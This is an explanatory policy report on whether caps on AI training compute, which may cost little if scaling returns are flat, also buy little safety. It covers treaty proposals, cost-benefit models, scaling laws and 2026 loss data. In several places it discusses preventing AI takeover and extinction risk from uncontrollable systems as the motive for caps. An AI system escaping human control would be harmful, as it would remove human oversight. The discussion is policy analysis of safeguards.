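# Do compute caps that cost little under flat scaling returns also buy little safety?

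## What is a compute cap, and why would flat returns make one look cheap?

A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computation a developer may use to train a single AI model. Advocates want to keep developers from building systems too dangerous to control. They propose limiting computation because inspectors can measure it. The largest training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and hard to hide.

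Much of the dispute over compute caps concerns how much benefit they would give up. If larger training runs still produce much better models, a cap withholds those models from everyone who would have used them. Some people think larger runs no longer bring much improvement, and infer that a cap would now give up little. Critics reply that a cap that holds back little capability also prevents little danger. Both arguments assume that larger runs now bring little improvement. That assumption is in doubt, and stating it properly requires a few definitions.

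### Training compute and what it buys

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers stored with a fractional part. FLOP measures the total work done, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 of those chips one week. They report that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

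Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model reads a large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to better predict each next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training covers all later changes to the parameters, including reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. It shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training and similar enhancements can have an effect equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more training compute, though fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually took only about 1 percent of the pretraining compute when they wrote. Running the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute, which a cap on training does not limit.

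Pretraining has a standard yardstick, the pretraining loss: the model's average error in predicting the next token of text that it has not seen. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token),

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15 percent. Scaling laws are the regularities that researchers have found between training compute and this loss.

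Capability, unlike loss, is what a model can do, measured by its performance on tasks such as repairing a program or planning an experiment. Heim and Koessler note that improvements in loss tend to go with improvements in capability, but the formula doesn't predict which tasks a model will master when its loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9. "Flat returns" here means that a large increase in training compute adds little *capability*. A flattening loss curve is a reason to suspect flat returns but cannot establish them alone. For example, an older projection by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, had a billion-dollar version of a model reaching a pass rate of about 80 percent and a trillion-dollar version reaching only 90 percent. Users had already beaten both figures by finding better ways to apply existing models.

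### Caps and thresholds

Several laws already set thresholds for training compute, but none of those described here is a cap. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a compute threshold as a way to identify potentially dangerous models for more attention, such as capability evaluations, reporting duties and incident monitoring. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, imposed reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP. Developers who meet these duties may train models of any size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the European threshold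 by the end of 2028.

A compute cap bans developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computation. Such a ban is the main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote. A cap is binding if it stops training runs that developers would otherwise have carried out.

The difference affects cost. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds by arguing that requiring developers to register a large model has little downside, while rules that prevent people from using certain models in certain ways need careful cost-benefit analysis. A cap on training surely needs the same analysis.

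It also relies more on the link between compute and danger, which is loose. Heim and Koessler support thresholds, yet they call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. One reason is algorithmic progress: better methods reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed number of FLOP corresponds to more capability each year. Another is that some small models are dangerous and some large ones harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that training compute doesn't measure how a model spreads through the economy, so a model that stays in a laboratory may have the same FLOP count as one that millions of people rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

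Heim and Koessler answer that compute should serve only as a first filter, followed by evaluations. That works for a threshold, where a false alarm means some paperwork and testing for the developer. But a cap stops the model from being built, so evaluations can't correct a false alarm.

### Two proposals

The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to be fatal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP, a cap they call the "Strict Threshold". For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over the code, give inspectors access to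 the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

The draft separately limits post-training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP per run. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many with openly published parameters. Governments cannot recall published parameters, so Scher and colleagues aim to stop large modifications to these models instead. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition's technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even for runs above the cap.

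This cap would bind from its first day, because it is lower than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set it that low to leave room for better algorithms. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of existing ships. They would rather limit capability directly, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they use compute as "an available proxy". The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since these could raise capability even if compute were capped.

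Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposes a hard cap starting at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the other draft, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. A second cap would limit the speed of a running AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the rated output of 100,000 H100 chips. Developers would report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Under the rules in the essay's *Appendixes*, if a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the large model's training compute counts toward the small one's total. An international agency could later lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

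A footnote in Aguirre's chapter describes the training limit of 10^27 as more compute than had been used to train any AI system by then, so the limit did not yet bind. Training runs can reach such a limit quickly, since at fourfold growth a year the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months. Until runs reach the limit, it blocks no models, useful or dangerous.

### The two arguments

In this report, forgone value means the benefits society loses because a cap prevents or delays more capable models. The cheap-pause argument runs as follows.

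1. Returns are flat: a large increase in training compute now adds little capability.
2. Society benefits from a larger model only through what it can do beyond the models that already exist.
3. A binding cap therefore causes little forgone value.
4. A binding cap offers some chance of averting a grave harm.
5. When a precaution costs little, even a modest reduction in a grave risk justifies it.

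*Conclusion:* a cap on training compute is inexpensive, and easier to justify than it would be if returns were steep.

The premise of flat returns draws on sources that do not themselves call for a compute cap. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which the gains from raw compute shrink so far that even a company whose computing budget grows exponentially faster than its rivals' ends up with little advantage. The model covers next-token prediction, and the paper argues separately that differences in loss capture important differences in capability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of scaling, wrote in Fortune (2025) that the scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever".

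Claims that a pause would give up little tend to rest on how much good people can still get from existing models and ordinary research, rather than on flat returns. That good could be substantial even if the next model were far better. One commenter on Katja Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), a post in favor of pausing at once, expects "minimal disturbance" for the general population, and another sees much "untapped with the current frontier". Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AI tools built on smaller models would be an enormous industry even with compute caps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, maintain that the search for medical treatments can go on without superintelligence.

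Scher and colleagues, who are among the leading advocates of a cap, also concede that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and would burden industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think a 10 percent chance of human extinction is intolerable. The cheap-pause argument is for people who think the danger is much lower and would support a cap only if its drawbacks were smaller.

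A cap might even save developers money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. But a company that expected almost nothing from a $10 billion run would not pay for it, and then the cap would not bind. Flat returns and a binding cap can coexist only if developers are mistaken about what they are buying or want a small edge over a rival that is worth far more to them than to society.

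The symmetry objection grants the starting point and turns it around.

1. Returns are flat: a large increase in training compute now adds little capability.
2. A larger model endangers society only through what it can do beyond the models that already exist.
3. A binding cap therefore keeps little additional danger out of the world.

*Conclusion:* a cap on training compute removes little risk, and its low price is no argument for it.

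In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, the argument that a cap sacrifices little goes naturally with the argument that it prevents little. If developers with small budgets can nearly match the largest models, a world under a cap has nearly all the useful abilities it would have had without one, and nearly all the hazardous ones. Both arguments depend on flat returns. If larger training runs still bring large gains, a cap may sacrifice a great deal of benefit and prevent a great deal of harm.

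The best-known argument related to this objection comes from Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and doubts that large language models will lead to AI that transforms the world. Byrnes (2023) wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that, if he is right, a pause on the largest training runs is "probably counterproductive", because it would push effort into the algorithmic progress from which the real danger will come. This goes further than symmetry, because it implies that a cap would add risk. A commenter under Grace's post stays closer to the original objection, arguing that a pause while the immediate risk is low does little to reduce that risk at once and could backfire.

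People can oppose a ban without making the symmetry objection. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues against a proposed ban on superintelligence in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026). He denies that AI will slip from human control and expects it to bring large gains in medicine, transport and science. He therefore thinks a ban would forgo a lot of value for little safety, whereas someone who makes the symmetry objection thinks both the value and the safety are small, for the same reason.

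The weak point in that shared reason is that it treats capability as a single quantity, with benefit and danger rising together. In June 2026, Byrnes added a note regretting the word "plateau", because language models may keep improving at some things, as chess engines do every year, and still lack the abilities that would make them transformative. On that view, a cap could sacrifice real benefits while providing hardly any protection from an AI takeover. CSET raised the possibility that relatively small improvements may "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities. If a risky one came first, just above the cap, the cap could prevent a disaster while sacrificing almost no benefit.

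## When does the safety a cap buys shrink in step with its cost?

Suppose for now that capability is a single quantity, and that benefit and danger depend only on it. Let C be the training compute of the largest model developers build, and K(C) that model's capability. Let B(K) be the benefit society gets from AI of capability K, before subtracting the cost of training. Let R(K) be the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. B and R need a common unit, such as billions of dollars, so that one can be subtracted from the other.

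A binding cap lowers C, so society gives up some benefit and avoids some harm. For each unit of compute that the cap withholds, the chain rule of calculus gives

benefit forgone = B′(K) × K′(C)

harm avoided = R′(K) × K′(C)

where K′(C) is the capability that one more unit of compute adds, and B′(K) and R′(K) are the benefit and the harm that one more unit of capability adds.

Flat returns make K′(C), the capability gained per unit of extra compute, small. K′(C) multiplies both the benefit a cap forgoes and the harm it avoids, so if K′(C) falls to a tenth of its old value, both fall to a tenth. The ratio of harm avoided to benefit forgone stays at R′(K) / B′(K). The cap's net value is [R′(K) − B′(K)] × K′(C), so a smaller K′(C) brings it closer to zero without changing its sign. At a given level of capability, then, flat returns don't change whether a cap is worth having.

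### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, a cap prevents a tenfold increase in compute that would add 10 points of capability if returns are steep and 1 point if they are flat. Each point would bring society 20 units of benefit and 30 units of expected harm.

| | Steep returns | Flat returns |
|---|---|---|
| Capability withheld, in points | 10 | 1 |
| Benefit forgone, at 20 a point | 200 | 20 |
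| Harm avoided, at 30 a point | 300 | 30 |
| Net value of the cap | 100 | 10 |
| Net value after an enforcement cost of 15 | 85 | −5 |
| Net value if a point adds only 10 of harm, before enforcement | −100 | −10 |

A low cost does not by itself justify a cap. The cheap-pause argument relies on the second row, where the cost of the cap falls from 200 to 20, but the third row falls by the same factor. In the last row the cap costs just as little, and society would still be better off without it.

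The symmetry objection shows only that a low cost doesn't by itself make a cap worth adopting. A cap that removes only 30 of harm is still worth a net 10 before enforcement costs, and if the unit is a billion dollars, few governments would turn that down. To show that the cap is wrong, a critic has to argue that a point of capability brings more benefit than harm, or that enforcement would cost at least as much as the cap's net value.

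In the example, every point of capability adds the same benefit and the same harm. Suppose instead that the harm rises steadily, from 12 for the first point to 48 for the tenth. The ten points still add 300 of harm in total, so the cap is still worth 100 under steep returns. Under flat returns, the cap withholds only the first point, which avoids 12 of harm but forgoes 20 of benefit, for a net value of −8. So the ratio of harm avoided to benefit forgone stays the same for small changes around one level of capability, or over a longer range if B and R are close to straight lines. If harm grows faster than benefit, a cap that is worthwhile under steep returns can be a net loss under flat returns.

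This doesn't depend on how dangerous existing AI is, because the cap changes only the harm from additional capability, which is the slope of R and not its height. Someone could think that current models are very dangerous and still expect a cap on larger ones to remove little of the danger. A research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) makes a similar point about the diminishing returns that Gundlach and colleagues modeled. It suggests that restricting access to large-scale compute may become too limited a safety strategy, because small systems will have robust capabilities too.

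### What decides the ratio

The closest published relative of this result comes from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should run an advanced AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year but has a probability δ each year of ending human life. One more year is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, from a year of life worth around $250,000 and consumption of around $40,000. The size of the population and the rate at which society discounts the future multiply both sides, so they cancel.

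Flat returns would multiply growth (g) and danger (δ) by the same factor here, and that factor also cancels. Jones sets g at 10 percent. If δ is 1 percent, the gain of 10 outweighs the loss of 6 and society should start. If δ is 2 percent, the loss is 12 and it should not. If growth and danger are both cut to a tenth, the gain is 1 and the losses are 0.6 and 1.2, so the answers are the same.

Even the total risk worth taking is the same. In the 1 percent case, if people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their consumption, Jones finds it best to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the growth rate and the extinction rate are both a tenth as high, the formula gives 400 years and the same one-in-three chance of extinction.

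The one-in-three chance of extinction in Jones's model depends heavily on logarithmic utility. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), the best stopping point comes after 4.5 years, at a 4 percent risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a more cautious result. With realistic risk aversion, their planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might not develop transformative AI at all unless the risk could be eliminated. The possible gains outweigh that risk only if well-being can grow without limit.

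These disagreements are about R′(K) / B′(K), so better measurements of scaling wouldn't settle them. Jones describes the values of δ as "completely made up", and estimates of the benefit are hardly firmer. In a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) reports seeing no great analysis of what a halt to frontier training would forgo. Guthmann sensibly proposes asking how much economic growth would be lost over one year, five years or longer if people could still fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them and reorganize companies to use them. That loss is one measure of the benefit forgone, and it could be small even if the next model would have been much better, because people are still learning to use the last one.

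### Costs that do not shrink

Enforcement adds a cost that doesn't shrink with the amount of capability a cap withholds. In the example, each point of capability withheld has a net benefit of 10, so a cap that costs 15 to enforce must withhold more than 1.5 points to be worthwhile. Enforcement is a minor deduction under steep returns, where a cap withholds many points, but under flat returns it determines whether the cap is worthwhile. This is a real difficulty for the cheap-pause argument, but only if returns are flat.

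Part of the cost is monitoring. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules for slowing a frontier laboratory and lists what a regulator would have to observe for each. If a pause requires all compute to serve customers, the regulator must check that none of it trains or improves models. If a pause moves research compute to safety work, the regulator must also check that this work really is safety research. A limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe would require outside assessors to estimate that risk. None of these tasks gets easier when each FLOP adds less capability.

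The monitoring a compute cap needs depends mainly on where governments set it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, reporting starts with runs that 16 H100 chips can finish in about a week. In the same time, a run at their cap of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1,600 chips, and a run at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would take about 1.6 million. Inspectors can find clusters of a million chips by their buildings and power lines. A cap low enough to need reports from the owners of 16 chips affects universities and ordinary companies.

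Enforcement also gives power to whoever runs it. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a blog post by thedavidsj, warns that strict control of the world's compute could help create a permanent authoritarian society, particularly while democracies are weakening. AI chips are harder to control without surveillance than uranium, to which advocates often compare them, because the chips are themselves general-purpose. Governments can control uranium without watching anyone who uses electricity. Thedavidsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips, spent months looking for a way to block only the dangerous uses and leave other users their privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

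Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, another page of their online supplement, calls a ban on one research program "a drop in the bucket" for states that already regulate a great deal. It cites the bans on chemical weapons and the nuclear arms treaties. They agree that the bar for intervention should be high, but think superintelligence easily meets it.

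The two positions are partly about different policies. A cap that affects a handful of companies with enormous data centers does look like one more regulation. But the lower the cap, the more it requires control over the whole supply of chips, which is no longer ordinary regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the added power this control creates because they put R′(K) extremely high. Someone who supports a cap because it seems to sacrifice little can't rely on such a high estimate, so even a small chance of entrenched authoritarian rule could outweigh everything else in their calculation.

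Enforcement costs aren't entirely fixed, though. If extra compute adds little capability, a developer gains little by cheating and society loses little if one does, so inspections could be less strict. This helps only if developers also believe they have little to gain, which isn't guaranteed.

### Caps that stop nothing, and money saved

Suppose governments set a cap at 10^27 FLOP and no developer wants to train anything that large. The cap leaves B and R unchanged, so the enforcement cost of 15 achieves nothing for now. Flat returns make this more likely because they give developers a reason to stop scaling up even without a cap.

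Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out how large a model a company without competitors would train. The company chooses the number of parameters n and the number of training tokens d. Training takes about 6nd FLOP, so the bill is 6nd divided by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Quality rises roughly as n to the power 0.3 if d grows in proportion to n. Doubling both quadruples the training bill and raises quality by about 23 percent. Each customer starts paying once the model passes some minimum quality, so a better model brings in more revenue. The company stops at the size beyond which the extra revenue no longer covers the extra cost.

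A cap above the training size a firm would choose anyway doesn't bind. A cap slightly below that size binds but costs the firm almost nothing, because the last bit of training would have earned barely more than it cost.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a period in which developers held off on much larger pretraining runs, without any cap, because work on reasoning gave comparable gains "for a tiny fraction of the cost". It also quotes a prediction that pretraining would resume once those cheaper gains ran out. A cap could therefore have no effect one year and constrain developers the next.

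When a cap binds, it saves the cost of the runs it prevents. If the tenfold run in the example costs 8, the cap nets 10 − 15 + 8 = 3 under flat returns, instead of the −5 it netted before counting that saving. The saving depends on the compute withheld rather than the capability, so it doesn't shrink when returns flatten. It is the only part of the cheap-pause argument that the symmetry objection doesn't apply to, and it isn't trivial, because frontier training runs are expensive.

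However, the saving is easy to overstate, because companies own or lease most of their chips for years, and a developer that cannot use them for one giant run will use them for something else. Society then saves the value of that other use, which in some cases would also raise capability.

### Why developers might pay for very little

It may seem odd that a company would pay for a run that brings society so little. Hao and Merrill find a related puzzle. If the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, developers already spend more on training than would maximize profit. Their spending makes sense in the model only if willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality. That may be true, and the returns in revenue would then be far from flat. But the model leaves out competition, which could also explain the spending.

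Competition makes a developer's private return differ from society's because some of what the developer gains comes from its rivals. Suppose the run in the example costs 25 under flat returns. It brings society only 20 of benefit, so it wastes 5 even before counting the harm. Even a developer that could charge customers for the entire benefit would lose money. But if the slightly better model also takes 10 of revenue from a competitor, the developer collects 30 and goes ahead. Society gains nothing from that 10, because the competitor loses the same amount.

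In a companion paper, Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the gap. Three laboratories race toward AI that surpasses human experts. The first to arrive has the best odds of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added up) before a laboratory accepts it. A rule that binds all three and maximizes their joint payoff accepts the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory acting alone demands 8.3 points:

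- 0.25 because it wants its reward sooner
- 0.5 because it ignores the harm its speed does to the other two
- 7.5 because delay worsens its odds of winning the prize

These figures illustrate a mechanism rather than measure one. Most of the 8.3 follows from Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories in the model would devote half their compute to research.

It is also unclear how much of the prize would remain under flat returns. In Gan's model, more research compute always brings the goal closer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that small developers will nearly match large ones, customers will have little reason to pay extra for the largest model, and the prize should shrink too. A tiny improvement earns a developer a large private return only in a market where being slightly ahead wins a lot of business, as it does in some software markets.

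Developers also don't account for harm to other people. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) shows that firms can adopt a new technology too fast when they bear only part of the damage it causes. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes the same bias as a distorted payoff that counts society's gains more heavily than its losses. For example, suppose a larger model is equally likely to bring society a gain of 10 or a loss of 12. Society loses 1 on average, but a developer that keeps the whole gain and bears half of any loss gains 2 on average. If both outcomes shrink to a tenth of their size, society still loses on average and the developer still gains, so flat returns don't remove this bias.

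Leaving harm aside, a firm may also train less than would be best for society. In Hao and Merrill's model, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, so buyers keep a surplus worth half of the firm's profit before training costs. The firm ignores that surplus when it decides how much to train.

So a binding cap shows only that developers expected to profit from larger runs. The benefit to society could be much smaller than that profit, or somewhat larger.

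### What the symmetry assumes

Even without enforcement costs and savings on training, cost and safety shrink in step only if six assumptions hold.

1. **One index of capability determines both benefit and harm.** This fails if the abilities people want differ from the ones they fear (see "Do the benefits and the dangers come from the same abilities?").
2. **The curves are smooth**, so that a small gain in capability brings only a small increase in harm. A threshold effect would break this (see "Can a small gain in capability bring a large jump in danger?").
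3. **Nothing replaces the compute that a cap withholds.** If developers turn to better algorithms or more inference compute, capability keeps rising under the cap (see "If training compute is capped, where does progress go instead?").
4. **Time has no value in itself.** Safety research during a delay could reduce the harm from models of every capability (see "What does waiting buy when nobody knows how long returns will stay flat?").
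5. **Everyone knows the curves.** In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will prove disastrous, so society does best to adopt it gradually and learn. Benefit and damage both scale with the technology's productivity, yet faster growth can call for *slower* adoption. The damage from a possible disaster then grows faster too, and a short delay matters little to the total benefit. The section on waiting covers this as well.
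6. **The cap never changes.** In practice governments may tighten it or lift it, and what they do later can matter more than what it stops at first (see "Does a lax cap make a stricter one easier, and what if it is lifted?").

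## Have returns to training compute been flat?

People use "flat returns" for three different claims:

- Loss falls slowly as training compute grows.
- Capability rises slowly as loss falls.
- The best models improve slowly from one year to the next.

The cheap-pause argument needs a small K′(C), the capability gained from one more unit of compute. For pretraining, the chain rule splits K′(C) into two links:

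K′(C) = K′(L) × L′(C)

Here L′(C) is the change in loss from one more unit of compute, and K′(L) is the change in capability per unit of loss. Both are negative, so their product is positive. Returns are flat if either is close to zero.

Yearly progress is another quantity:

capability gained in a year ≈ K′(C) × compute added + gains from better methods

How much models improve in a year depends on how much compute developers add and how much methods improve, as well as on returns to compute. Progress can therefore be slow despite steep returns if developers add little compute, or fast despite flat returns if methods get better. Most of the public evidence concerns yearly progress and is easy to mistake for evidence about K′(C).

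### What the scaling law implies

Researchers describe the loss of a well-trained model with the formula

L(C) = L0 + A × C^(−α).

L0 is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text isn't fully predictable. The other term is the reducible loss, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α). If α is 0.05, that factor is 0.89, so the reducible loss falls by about 11 percent. Halving it would take about a million times the compute.

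Estimates of α differ. Gundlach and colleagues mainly use 0.155, from work of 2022 in which model size and data grow together, and compare it with an older figure of 0.057. Tenfold compute removes 30 percent of the reducible loss with the newer exponent and 12 percent with the older one. Their version of the formula is L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155), which gives these values:

| Training compute, in FLOP | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
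|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 | |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10^27 | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

The top row is the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, and the bottom row is Aguirre's. Under this formula, the thousandfold increase in compute between them raises the typical probability of the right token from about 15 to 17 percent.

Loss falls slowly with compute, but it has done so for as long as researchers have measured it, and the largest gains in AI came while developers were moving along this same curve. A wall would mean that loss falls more slowly than the formula predicts. Whether a 0.03 change in loss is large or small depends on K′(L), which the formula does not give.

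### Why small developers might catch up

Gundlach and colleagues use the curve to compare two developers. One always spends $1,000 on a training run, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. The other starts with the same budget and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which multiplies their compute by 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which have the effect of another factor of 2.8. After t years the gap between their losses is

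gap = A × (3.92^t × C0)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C0)^(−α),

where C0 is the starting compute, 3.92 is 1.4 × 2.8, and 14 is 3.92 × 3.57. With α at 0.155, the gap widens to about 0.20 in a little over three years and then narrows. After ten years it is down to 0.09, although the larger developer is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. With the older exponent, the gap keeps widening for about ten years.

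The gap in loss between the two developers closes because shared progress in hardware and algorithms moves both toward the same floor, L0. Without that progress, diminishing returns would only slow the gap's growth, since the small developer's loss would stay constant while the larger developer's kept falling. The result therefore assumes that better methods reach everyone, which is doubtful when laboratories keep their methods secret.

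To connect loss with capability, Gundlach and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. As loss falls, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. The gap in scores eventually closes too, but partly because the fitted curve levels off at 80 percent, which no model in their data had passed. They also find that the larger developer keeps its advantage longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. For example, a model that gets 80 percent of questions right will get five in a row right 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a model that gets 70 percent right.

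They also calculate how many tokens an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts text better, with a 5 percent chance of error. By their formula, this is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, or 13 tokens for a gap of 0.20 and 265 for a gap of 0.01. They take the growing number as a sign of convergence. This seems to me the weakest part of their case, since 265 tokens is less than a page.

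They derive convergence from the scaling law but have only weak evidence that it has happened. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best had come close to the best model at any price on a harder version of MMLU. But that comparison holds fixed the price of running a model, not the compute used to train it. When they sorted models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether their theory applies to reinforcement learning or to training on synthetic data, where a system learns from something other than a fixed body of human text.

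### From the reports of a wall to GPT-5

Late in 2024, news reports said leading laboratories were disappointed with their newest and largest models. In a working draft from January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that major companies were turning to reasoning at inference time instead. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. GPT-5 replaced it in ChatGPT less than six months later.

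OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it used to train GPT-5, but outside analysts estimated that it used less than for GPT-4.5, mainly because the pretraining run was smaller. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported record results in mathematics, programming and health. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 also beat o3, the company's earlier reasoning model, while writing 50 to 80 percent fewer tokens.

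OpenAI's return to a smaller model after building a much larger one shows that reasoning was the better investment at the time, but not that returns to size were flat. Some evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 gained a good deal from its size. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A commenter under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 forum post, gives horizons of 5 minutes for GPT-4, 9 minutes for GPT-4o fourteen months later, and 30 to 40 minutes for GPT-4.5. The commenter adds that GPT-4.5 differed in other ways, including training on written-out reasoning, so the gain can't all be attributed to size.

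Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of frontier models' capabilities and found that progress on three of them sped up when reasoning models arrived. On those three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

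METR's more recent results, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also show rapid progress, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). So the claim that frontier progress has been slow is false for mathematics and programming, whatever the returns to compute were.

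### The loss data of November and December 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer the pretraining loss of the leading models. That month, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the company's own loss measurements for 13 models and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety limits. OpenAI had tested its base models, which have only been pretrained, on a fixed sample of its internal code.

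KIberblick reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Current models score below 0.8, and a newer one scores about 0.76. These scores mean that the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the newest model. Pachocki links the drop to 0.76 with a run of solutions to long-open mathematical problems. He expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which.

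Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures by release date, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about a year at the later one. The multiple depends on the fit, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

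Loss fell unevenly before the break, which a straight line hides. Most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored little better. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The exception in between was GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from after the break. GPT-4.5 was also the only much larger model OpenAI built in that period, so its lower loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that more compute had stopped helping.

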